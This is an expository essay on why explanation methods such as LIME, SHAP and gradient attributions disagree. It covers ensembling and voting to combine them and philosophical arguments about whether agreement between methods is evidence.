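The last column gives the averages for random rankings with random signs. Feature agreement is easy to overrate when there are few features, because two lists of five features out of seven always share at least three. Rank agreement is easy to underrate, because its chance level is one divided by the number of features and it therefore tends to be low on datasets with many features.

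### How often methods conflict, and how people choose

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most considered methods to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought the attributions themselves could not be compared between methods, because LIME gives regression coefficients and SHAP gives shares of a prediction. The interviewees came from mailing lists on explainable machine learning, so they probably use several methods more often than most data scientists do.

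The team then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, gradient × input (which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input). One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features and a risk score. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has more features, but a longer list of features lowers agreement by chance alone.

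The results for text and images show that agreement between methods depends heavily on the features being ranked. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings of about 44 words, the average length of these texts, would score about 0.02, so a score below 0.1 can still be better than chance. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole segments of the picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

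In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations chosen because they conflicted. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and another five did not know what to do. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when the purpose is to find flaws. LIME's list for the newsgroup classifier was useful because it included "Posting", a word nobody would have expected to matter.

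A more recent study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found a similar mix of agreement and conflict. It ranked features by overall importance across 100 explained cases. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.52, which could easily be chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The correlation does not reflect this disagreement because it covers only the shared features.

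### Three causes of disagreement

Methods can disagree because they compute different quantities. For example, the linear score has a weight of 0.1 on income, in thousands, and an applicant earns 40 when the population mean is 60. The plain gradient for income is 0.1, gradient × input is +4, and the marginal SHAP attribution is $0.1\times(40-60)=-2$. All three values are exact. The SHAP attribution is negative only because this applicant earns less than average.

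Estimation error can also make two methods disagree, even if they would give the same answer with unlimited computing time. Krishna and colleagues used large samples to limit this error, so it is unlikely to explain most of their results. In everyday use it can be substantial, and it differs between methods. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed, grouped age into bands, and compared the resulting change in age's attribution with the variation between repeated runs. The change exceeded the variation in all six test conditions for Kernel SHAP but in only two for LIME, which was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. Someone who compares a single run of each method may therefore mistake LIME's noise for a real difference. The rankings were much steadier than the attributions, with a median correlation above 0.979 before and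 after the grouping.

The third cause is that methods fit the classifier over different neighbourhoods of the input. Suppose a model with one feature outputs $f(x)=x^3-3x$, and we want the slope of the best straight line around $x=0$. If the line has to fit the outputs at normally distributed points with standard deviation $\sigma$, its slope is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\xi f(\xi)]}{\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]}=\frac{3\sigma^4-3\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}=3\sigma^2-3$$

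where $\xi$ is the random shift. In a very small neighbourhood, the slope is close to −3, and with $\sigma=2$ it is +9. The two explanations have opposite signs, and each is right about its own neighbourhood.

### Local approximations of one function

Eight common methods, LIME, Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods among them, turn out to do the same thing with different settings. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that each one fits a linear model $g$ to the classifier $f$ around the input $x_0$:

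$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

The distribution $\mathcal Z$ determines how the copies of $x_0$ are altered, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on them.

| Method | How the copies differ from the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (a continuous LIME) | Normal noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradients |
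| Plain gradient | Noise shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | All features multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | All features multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Features switched off, mostly a few at a time | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Features switched one at a time | Outputs |

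This version of Kernel SHAP switches a feature off by setting it to zero, so its baseline is all zeros. Some popular methods do not fit the scheme, such as Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image.

For a linear model, the methods that add noise recover the weights $\beta_i$, and the others return $\beta_i x_i$. Han and colleagues found the same two groups when they explained a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of countries. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations, and the five methods that scale features or switch them off gave explanations similar to one another's. Krishna and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern. In their results, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient × input, while pairs that mixed the two groups consistently disagreed.

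Han and colleagues also tested which methods were best at identifying unimportant features, which should barely affect the output when changed. The methods that scale features or switch them off did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added a little noise. In this kind of evaluation, the method that most resembles the test therefore scores best.

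They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $\min_g\max_x\ell$, the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. The proof finds an input where the explanation is bad and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem implies that a method can be called the best only for a specified neighbourhood. It does not show that a method fails near the applicant, because the input used in the proof may be far away.

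For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model. This is good advice for someone who wants to know how the output responds to small changes. But SHAP is still suitable for explaining why a score differs from the average, because its value for a linear model, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, is the right answer to that question.

### Checking what a disagreement means

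Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path from baseline to input, and a way of altering the input. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, whether a probability or a raw score, and divide the input into the same features. The analyst should then compare the value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error by rerunning it with a much larger budget. The analyst should report a real disagreement only if a difference remains after all these checks.

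This procedure would resolve many apparent conflicts, including the one between the gradient of 0.1 and the SHAP attribution of −2. But the rule is too strict if it means that we can learn nothing about the model from other disagreements. A linear model has the same slope in every neighbourhood, so slopes of −3 and +9 prove that $x^3-3x$ is not linear. We can draw this conclusion because we know exactly how the two calculations differ. If two methods differ in their baseline, neighbourhood and output at once, the cause of the conflict is much harder to identify.

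### Why an average can help

Instead of tracing a conflict to its cause, one can average the attributions. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposed this for heatmaps, which show attributions as colours on an image, and *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) used the same argument to protect them against manipulation. Both works assume that a single true explanation $t$ exists. If $J$ methods give the attributions $e_1,\dots,e_J$ with mean $\bar e$, then

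$$\|\bar e-t\|^2=\frac1J\sum_j\|e_j-t\|^2-\frac1J\sum_j\|e_j-\bar e\|^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the average. The right side is the methods' mean squared error minus a term for their spread, so averaging helps most when the methods differ most. For example, if a feature's correct attribution is 0.5 and three methods give 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, their average is 0.7. Its squared error is 0.04, while the mean of the three methods' squared errors is 0.18. But the method that gave 0.6 has a squared error of only 0.01, so anyone who knew which method was best would do better using it alone.

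The equation follows from algebra alone and holds for any $t$. Even if $t$ were the correct explanation of another bank's classifier, the average would be closer to it than the methods typically are. The result therefore cannot show that the average explains this classifier correctly, or that a single true explanation exists.

How much averaging helps depends on what kind of errors the methods make. Suppose each attribution is the correct one plus an error $b$ that all the methods share and independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the average is then

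$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{J}$$

With $b=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the expected squared error of the average is 0.05 for one method and 0.02 for four, and it never falls below 0.01 however many methods are added. If the noise is correlated between methods, this limit is higher, rising to 0.03 at a correlation of 0.5.

Explanation methods are likely to share errors, since many of them run the classifier on unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attackers trained a model to discriminate on real data but not on the altered inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on, so neither method's explanations revealed the discrimination, and averaging them would not reveal it either.

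### When the average answers no question

An average of different quantities may have no meaning, even if every method is exact. For the applicant with an income of 40, SHAP gives +1 against a population with a mean income of 30 and −2 against one with a mean of 60. The average, −0.5, is meaningful in this case because it is the attribution against an equal mixture of the two populations, whose mean is 45. It is not the attribution against either population alone.

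The average of a gradient and a SHAP attribution is worse, because it depends on the units of measurement. With incomes in thousands and a mean of 60, the gradient is 0.1, the SHAP attribution is −2 and their average is −0.95. If the bank records incomes in millions, the same classifier has a gradient of 100. The SHAP attribution is still −2, but the average is +49. Scaling each method's attributions to the same total first does not solve the problem, because the change of units also makes income's gradient larger relative to those of the other features. Pixels all have the same unit, so this problem does not arise in the image experiments that make up much of the research on averaging.

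### Choosing the weights

A weighted average can favour the better methods if there is a way to identify them. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) calculate new weights for every prediction. To make an explanation more faithful, they choose the weights that give the combined attribution the lowest infidelity, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual changes in output. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Infidelity is a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver finds the optimum quickly. Putting all the weight on one method is allowed, so the best combination cannot have a higher infidelity than the best single method. In practice they estimate the weights from 50 random alterations of the input, and they prove that the loss from estimating them shrinks in proportion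 to one over the square root of the number of alterations.

They tested this on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with seven explanation methods and five networks. Lower infidelity is better:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Weights chosen for infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
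| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

On every network, the plain average beat at least five of the seven methods but not the best one, much as expected from the algebra. On 200 new alterations, the chosen weights gave 7–13% lower infidelity than the best single method. A method's weight often varied from almost 0 to almost 1 across images, so no fixed set of weights would have done as well.

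But the weights improve only the measures they are chosen to improve. In a parallel test of robustness to small changes in the input, the weights chosen to reduce infidelity did worse than the plain average on four of five networks. Decker and colleagues' method can optimise both measures together, but someone must still decide which measures matter. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that common measures of faithfulness conflict with one another on tabular data. Even exact Shapley values can have high infidelity.

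Low infidelity can also be achieved without an ensemble. Sarpong and Commey explain that the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is the solution of a least-squares regression of the output changes on the alterations. For a loan classifier with ten features, one could calculate it directly. For an image with many thousands of pixels, the regression would need far more runs of the classifier, and choosing the ensemble's seven weights is a substitute that takes less computation.

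Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, instead weights each method by its robustness. This weighted average and the plain average both did better on infidelity than the median or the single most robust explanation. The two averages performed similarly when the methods were about equally robust, because the weights are then nearly equal.

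Another approach gives less weight to features on which the methods disagree, by dividing each feature's average attribution by the standard deviation across methods plus a small constant. This can reverse a ranking on which all the methods agree. Suppose three methods all give income an attribution of 0.2 but give history 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Every method ranks history above income, but with a constant of 0.1, income scores $0.2/0.1=2$ and history scores $0.6/0.345\approx1.7$.

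### Ensembles as elections

Rankings can also be combined by voting, which avoids the problem of units. The Borda count, for instance, gives each feature points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026), the question is when such rules work. Their theoretical guarantees assume that the rankings are independent and that each is a noisy copy of one true ranking $\pi^*$, with a probability that falls as the distance from it grows:

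$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*)\propto e^{-\gamma\,d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

Xu and colleagues applied ten explanation methods to networks that classified photographs and medical images. They combined the methods' rankings of image patches with four voting rules, first using all ten methods and then only a top group. For the top group, they chose the smallest one whose distances from the combined ranking passed a statistical test of the noise model. They evaluated each explanation by masking its 20 most important patches and recording two scores: the classifier's performance and how its predictions compared with those for the unmasked image. Lower scores indicate a better explanation.

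| Data and score | Best single method | Plain average | Voting, all methods | Voting, selected methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, performance | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.30–0.32 |
| ImageNet, predictions | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.37–0.43 |
| Skin images, performance | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Skin images, predictions | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.54–0.57 |

Combining all ten methods usually did no better than the best single one, and the plain average was always worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that ensembles consistently improve on the best explanation once the methods fit the noise model. Three of the four rows support this conclusion, but on ImageNet the best single method still scored better than the ensemble for predictions.

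It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the noise model, because the selection leaves out some methods, and dropping poor ones would help almost any ensemble. The published table does not include a plain average of the selected methods, which would have helped to settle this. The statistical test has another limit. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the test measures distances from the ensemble's own ranking. If all the methods share a bias, their rankings can cluster around the wrong answer and still pass the test.

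Xu and colleagues found that ensembles of networks trained on the same data did about as well as ensembles of networks trained on separate parts of a dataset, so a lack of independence between the networks mattered little. This result concerns dependence between models, and we cannot infer from it whether LIME and SHAP make the same mistakes about one model.

### Reporting only what the methods share

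The remaining option is to report only the features on which the methods agree. Roy and colleagues, whose work Pirie summarises, keep the top features that have the same sign in every explanation. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages the rankings from three methods for neural networks and penalises a feature whose signs conflict instead of dropping it. If a feature's three attributions are $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, their plain average is 0 and the feature disappears, but it still counts as somewhat relevant in the penalised ranking.

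*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of the classifier's training objective, which lets developers set how much the explanations may differ. This produces a different model, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain the one a bank already uses.

A list of shared features will contain fewer conflicts by construction, but whether those features deserve more trust depends on why the methods agree on them. Adding a method can only shorten the list or leave it unchanged, because any single method can exclude a feature. In the credit-risk comparison, a shared top ten would exclude home ownership, although LIME ranked it first. It would also exclude employment in the explanation for the self-employed applicant B, because SHAP gave employment exactly 0 although the classifier used it.

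## The argument that agreement between methods is evidence

When several imperfect methods all find that income led to a loan applicant's rejection, it seems unlikely that they are all wrong in the same way. The modern form of this argument comes from *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Levins explained that a complete model of interacting species might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each, so biologists simplify. They then can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed using several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that if the models all lead to similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

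One of Levins's examples concerned whether species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Three models supported the same conclusion. One had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and the third followed a single gene with two variants. Levins also described a case of misleading agreement, in which two models implied that populations with a higher growth rate are smaller on average. But both models unintentionally made a high growth rate also cause an overcrowded population to crash faster, and adding outside predators to the simpler model can reverse the result.

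Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to measurements, experiments and the senses, and gave a probabilistic argument for it. A derivation with ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, is sound only about 60% of the time, because $0.95^{10}\approx0.6$. But when $m$ independent derivations lead to the same result and each fails with probability $p_0$, the result loses all its support with probability $p_0^m$, because every derivation must fail. For three derivations that each fail 40% of the time, this is 6.4%. Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness" when people wrongly assume their methods are independent.

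Hancox-Li applied this reasoning to machine learning. On this view, an explanation is robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all produce it. The chance that the explanation is unreliable is the product of the chances that each method is unreliable, so several slightly unreliable methods could together give a fairly reliable result. Hancox-Li was mainly interested in patterns in the world, but the argument applies first to the classifier. If the methods agree that the classifier used income, it probably did.

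Multiplying the failure probabilities, however, overstates the evidence that agreement between explanation methods provides. It suits derivations because one sound derivation establishes a result. An explanation method that fails usually returns a wrong answer, so we must compare the chance that all the methods are wrong with the chance that they are all right. Suppose three independent methods answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 40% of the time. They are all wrong in 6.4% of cases and all right in 21.6%, so when they agree, they are wrong 23% of the time. If each method is wrong 60% of the time, they are wrong 77% of the time when they agree, and this rate rises as more such methods agree.

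### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises: the methods address the same question about the classifier, each does better than chance, their errors are independent, and they agree. The conclusion is that the shared result is probably not an artefact of the methods.

Two explanation methods often address different questions. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require methods to share a goal before they are compared, and they rule out comparing a global SHAP explanation with a local LIME one. But two local explanations can also measure different things. For the linear score with a weight of 0.1 on income, the gradient and the SHAP attribution for income are both positive when an applicant earns 40 and the mean is 30. This agreement means little, because if the mean were 60, the SHAP attribution would be negative and the gradient would be the same.

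An auditor can avoid this problem by asking a coarser question, such as whether the output depends on income at all. Many methods can help answer that question, but the answer is less informative than an attribution.

Suppose, then, that the question is simply whether a feature matters, in a sense that everyone has agreed on, and that the chance beforehand is 0.5. Each method flags a feature with probability 0.8 if it matters and 0.3 if it doesn't. If $n$ methods with independent errors all flag the feature, the probability that it matters is

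$$\frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n+0.3^n}$$

If half of the features matter, and each method independently flags 80% of those that matter and 30% of those that don't, a feature has a 0.73 probability of mattering when one method flags it, 0.88 when two do and 0.95 when three do. Each flag multiplies the odds that the feature matters by the ratio of 0.8 to 0.3. If a method flagged 80% of features whether they mattered or not, its flags would be worthless as evidence, however often they coincided with those of other methods.

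The starting probability matters just as much. Suppose a classifier has 100 features and only five matter. Three methods of this quality will on average agree on 2.6 of the five features that matter and 2.6 of the 95 that don't, so a feature they agree on has a 0.50 probability of mattering, down from 0.95. An auditor who checks one suspicious feature can therefore learn more from agreement on it than someone who searches thousands of genes or pixels for any agreement.

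Nobody knows which values should replace 0.8 and 0.3 for a real black box. Proofs show that SHAP can do no better than a coin toss in the worst case, so no such values hold for every classifier and every question. Researchers would have to measure them on classifiers of the relevant kind.

### When the methods share a fault

Now suppose there is a 25% chance of a shared fault that makes every method flag the feature, whether or not it matters. Otherwise the methods work as before. The probability that the feature matters becomes

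$$\frac{0.25+0.75\cdot0.8^n}{(0.25+0.75\cdot0.8^n)+(0.25+0.75\cdot0.3^n)}$$

| Methods, all flagging the feature | Feature matters, if errors are independent | Feature matters, if a shared fault is possible | The shared fault is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

When ten methods all flag the feature, their agreement probably reflects the fault, because ten independent methods would all flag it only 11% of the time even if it matters. As more methods agree, the probability that the feature matters falls back towards its starting value of 0.5.

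The feature can therefore be more likely to matter when one method doesn't flag it than when all of them do. If three methods flag the feature and a fourth doesn't, the fault can't be present, and the probability that the feature matters is 0.84. If all four flag it, the probability is 0.69.

How far agreement can mislead depends on how likely the fault is and how often the methods miss features that matter. With a 1% chance of the fault, the probability peaks at 0.96 with five methods and is still 0.92 with ten. If the methods never missed a feature that matters, they would always agree on such a feature, and with a 25% chance of the fault the probability would keep rising towards 0.8 as methods were added. It would never exceed 0.8, because more methods with the same fault can't rule the fault out.

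A control can show whether the methods share a fault that makes them flag every feature. An analyst can add a column of random numbers that the classifier never reads and run the methods again. If the fault is present, they will all flag this column too. If even one of them doesn't, the fault is absent and the agreement of three methods gives the original 0.95. The control works only for faults that affect all features alike.

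### How independent the methods are

Schuster and Boge suggest that SHAP, LIME and saliency maps are, at first sight, subject to different sources of error. Some of their sources of error do differ, but the methods have a good deal in common:

| | Kernel SHAP | LIME | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the classifier on inputs nobody submitted | yes | yes | no | yes |
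| Needs a choice of substitute values | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Usually relies on random samples | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reduces the classifier to one number per feature | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence against some errors than others. Kernel SHAP and LIME draw separate random samples, so if they agree, sampling noise is unlikely to explain their shared result. Their agreement is much weaker evidence against an error from composite inputs, because both methods use them. This is why Slack and colleagues' attack worked on both.

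Several explanation methods can also omit the same information because each gives only one number per feature. Suppose a classifier approves a card payment if the card and the buyer are both domestic or both foreign, and blocks it otherwise. A domestic buyer pays with a domestic card, and the baseline is a foreign buyer with a foreign card.

| Features that keep their values | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
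| card | 0 |
| buyer | 0 |
| card and buyer | 1 |

The card's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(0-1)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0$, and the buyer's is also 0. A linear model fitted to the four rows with equal weights, as in a version of LIME with a very wide neighbourhood, also gives both features a coefficient of 0. Both methods therefore indicate that neither feature matters, yet changing either one alone would block the payment. Occlusion, which switches features one at a time, would show this, as would LIME with more weight on the copies closest to the original.

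All these methods also explain the same trained classifier. They have to if the question is about the classifier, just as several thermometers have to be in the same bath to measure its temperature. But this is a problem if the question is about the world, because every method will reproduce what the classifier has wrongly learned. For example, LIME and SHAP could both have listed "Posting" as evidence of atheism.

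It is hard to find methods that address exactly the same question and still make independent errors. If two methods use the same value function, background and weights, they calculate the same quantity. For example, Kernel SHAP and a method that samples feature orders should agree if both have enough computing time. Their agreement is a useful check on the software and the sampling, but it can't show that the value function suits the auditor's question. Methods with different value functions could reveal more, but their results are harder to compare.

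Astronomers had a similar problem with the first image of a black hole, published in 2019. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) describes how the team linked eight radio telescopes at six locations. The data had so many gaps that countless images fit the data, and no other telescope could repeat the observation. The team therefore processed the same data with several programs that filled the gaps in different ways, and looked for features that all the images shared.

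Doboszewski and Elder take two warnings about such agreement from the philosopher Kent Staley. Convergence is spurious if one of the programs would have produced much the same image from very different data. The programs may also be less independent than they seem, because they may agree only through a shared assumption. Staley therefore requires that the methods also give different results when the phenomenon is absent. The team was cautious about detail too, and blurred the sharper images to match the resolution of the least sharp one. An auditor does something similar by reporting that income and history both mattered without ranking them.

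According to Doboszewski and Elder, this strategy is most useful where scientists have no established results to compare with and no other access to their object. An auditor who can run a classifier is much better off than these astronomers, because the auditor can submit new inputs at will or test the explanation methods on a classifier built to have known workings. Agreement matters most for questions that would take too many resources to test directly in these ways.

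### Whether false models can support a true result

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected the idea that agreement between models is evidence. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, reconstructs their argument. If at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. If all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for what they imply. But biologists use several models because each is false in some respect. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that models with a common biological assumption are not independent.

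The objection seems to apply to explanation methods too. LIME and SHAP both describe a complicated classifier as a simple sum, which is false as a complete description of almost any black box.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that useful models are partly true and partly false, and that comparing them helps to find out what follows from the true part. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share and $V_1,\dots,V_k$ the simplifications in which they differ. If the core implies the result $R$ together with each simplification, then

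$$C\wedge(V_1\vee V_2\vee\dots\vee V_k)\Rightarrow R$$

If the simplifications cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so the core alone implies $R$. If they cover only some, a wider range makes it more credible that $R$ follows from the core. Observation is still needed to support the core and test its predictions.

Weisberg illustrates this with pesticides. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of their average numbers is

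$$\frac{\text{predators}}{\text{prey}}=\frac{rb}{m}$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, and $b$ the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$. If it halves $r$ and doubles $m$, the ratio falls to a quarter, so the prey gain relative to their predators. Now let the environment support at most $K$ prey, and let $a$ be the rate at which predators catch them. The ratio then has an extra factor of $1-m/(abK)$, which also falls when $m$ rises. The endless oscillations of the simple model disappear, but the pesticide still favours the prey. It also does so in a model where predators can eat only so much. Weisberg concludes that such a result is conditional: if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide favours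 the prey.

Levins's reply suggests a way of using agreement that does not need independent errors. Suppose a bank's analysts accept any background with a mean income between 30 and 60. For an applicant who earns 70, the linear model gives income an attribution between +1 and +4, so income counts in the applicant's favour whichever of these backgrounds the analysts choose. For an applicant who earns 40, the attribution ranges from −2 to +1, so whether income counts for or against the applicant depends on the background. The analysts have covered all the admissible choices, so it doesn't matter that every calculation uses the same formula and the same classifier.

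Running SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients with their default settings does not cover the range of reasonable baselines and neighbourhoods, because these popular tools were not selected to span that range. Varying one setting systematically within one method may be more informative than adding another method.

Philosophers also disagree about whether models can corroborate one another in the way experiments do. According to Doboszewski and Elder, Nancy Cartwright argued that they can't, because models of the same phenomenon are often rivals and at most one of them can be right. Dethier (2022) argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that agreement between models confirms a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement between experiments.

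Cartwright's objection has little force against explanation methods, since LIME and SHAP can both be right about the quantities they calculate. Hancox-Li considers doubts about this kind of robustness less serious in machine learning because developers build the models from real data. For questions about the classifier itself, a more direct answer is that SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all run the classifier or calculate its gradients. They therefore start from observations of what they explain, although they may summarise those observations badly.

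### Methods that rule out rival explanations

The argument may not need the methods to be fully independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. Brown and others later saw the same motion with many other particles, liquids and containers, and physicists took this variety as evidence that moving molecules were the cause. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach points out that these experiments were far from independent. Seeing the motion in water makes it more likely that one will see it in ethanol too. If the way of suspending the particles had distorted the experiments with pollen, it would probably also have distorted those with dust.

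On Schupbach's account, a new experiment adds support if it can distinguish the favoured explanation from a rival that earlier results left open. Brown saw pollen particles moving in water, and the favoured explanation is that water molecules move them. One rival was a sexual drive in the pollen. Brown also tried mineral particles, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too, which a drive in pollen could not explain.

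Schupbach makes this precise with a measure of how strongly a hypothesis $H$ explains a result $E$, which Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sets out:

$$\mathcal{E}(E,H)=\frac{P(H\mid E)-P(H\mid\neg E)}{P(H\mid E)+P(H\mid\neg E)}$$

The measure runs from −1 to 1. For one method in the independent example, the probability that the feature matters is 0.73 if the method flags it and 0.22 if it doesn't, so the measure is about 0.53. It would be 0 for a method that flags features at random. A new method is useful if, given the earlier results, the favoured hypothesis strongly explains a positive result and the rival strongly explains a negative one. A positive result must then raise the probability of the favoured hypothesis.

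This account helps auditors choose explanation methods. Suppose three methods that use composite inputs all flag income, and an auditor worries that the composite inputs caused a false result. Another method of the same type can't settle this, but the auditor could compare the scores of real applicants who are nearly identical except for income. If this comparison is immune to the shared fault but otherwise has the same error rates as the other methods, a positive result raises the probability that income matters from 0.70 to 0.86. A positive result from a fourth method with the same fault would lower it from 0.70 to 0.69.

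Harris accepts that this account fits experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many comparisons of models. Molecules in water can explain why particles move in a laboratory. But if several epidemic models predict that a treatment will eradicate a disease, the fact that it will can't by itself explain their predictions. The explanation must also include the models being adequate, and not by luck. Harris sees a dilemma when the models make incompatible assumptions. Anyone who thinks at most one of them can be adequate has to reject this explanation, while anyone who thinks the differences are irrelevant must expect the models to agree anyway, so no rival explanation predicts that they will disagree.

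Harris compares these situations to questioning people about a murder. In one room, exactly one person saw it, and the others can only guess or lie. Suppose there are five people and four equally likely suspects, the witness is honest, and the others guess at random. If the first person asked names a particular suspect, the probability of that suspect's guilt rises from 25% to 40%. If the first three all name that suspect, it is 70%, and if all five do, it is 100%, because one of them must be the witness. Agreement is good evidence here, even though it can't be explained by everyone having seen the murder. In another room, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer, so asking a second person adds no evidence.

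Explanation methods that share a fault may agree because of it, just as people who promised to give the same answer will agree whether or not it is right. Their agreement is better evidence if at least one of the methods is adequate for the question, as when a group that agrees includes a witness. Harris notes that, for models, judging whether this condition holds requires some idea of what an adequate model would be and how well the collection covers the possibilities. Using a few popular perturbation methods doesn't ensure that any of them is adequate.

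The dilemma is less of a problem for explanations of a classifier than for epidemic models. If the classifier's output depends on income, this dependence can cause several methods to give income a large attribution, much as molecules cause particles to move. Harris reports a more relevant, practical objection from Ryan O'Loughlin, that climate models differ in so many respects at once that their agreement doesn't rule out any particular rival hypothesis. SHAP and integrated gradients also differ in several respects, so an analyst who wants to exclude one source of error should look for two methods that differ only in whether they are subject to it.

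### Criteria for agreement and stability

Unreliable methods can still agree by chance, so Schuster and Boge require each method to pass its own test before anyone compares it with others. Let $X(z)$ and $\hat X(z)$ be two methods' explanations of a case $z$, which is an input together with its output. The function $\varphi$ converts the second method's explanation into the form of the first, for instance by turning Shapley values into a heatmap, and $d$ is the distance between explanations.

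| | Same or similar cases | Clearly different cases $z$ and $z'$ |
|---|---|---|
| One method | $d(X(z),X(z'))<\delta_1$ | $d(X(z),X(z'))>\delta_2$ |
| Two methods | $d(X(z),\varphi(\hat X(z)))<\varepsilon_1$ | $d(X(z),\varphi(\hat X(z')))>\varepsilon_2$ |

The thresholds depend on the context, and similar criteria apply to explanations of whole models.

The right-hand column is meant to detect methods that hardly respond to the classifier. A program that prints "income, history, age" for everyone is perfectly stable, and two copies of it agree perfectly. Schuster and Boge cite real examples of this failure. One study compared saliency maps of trained networks with maps of untrained networks with random parameters, and most kinds of map looked strikingly similar in both cases. Agreement between several such maps of a trained network therefore reveals little about what the network has learned.

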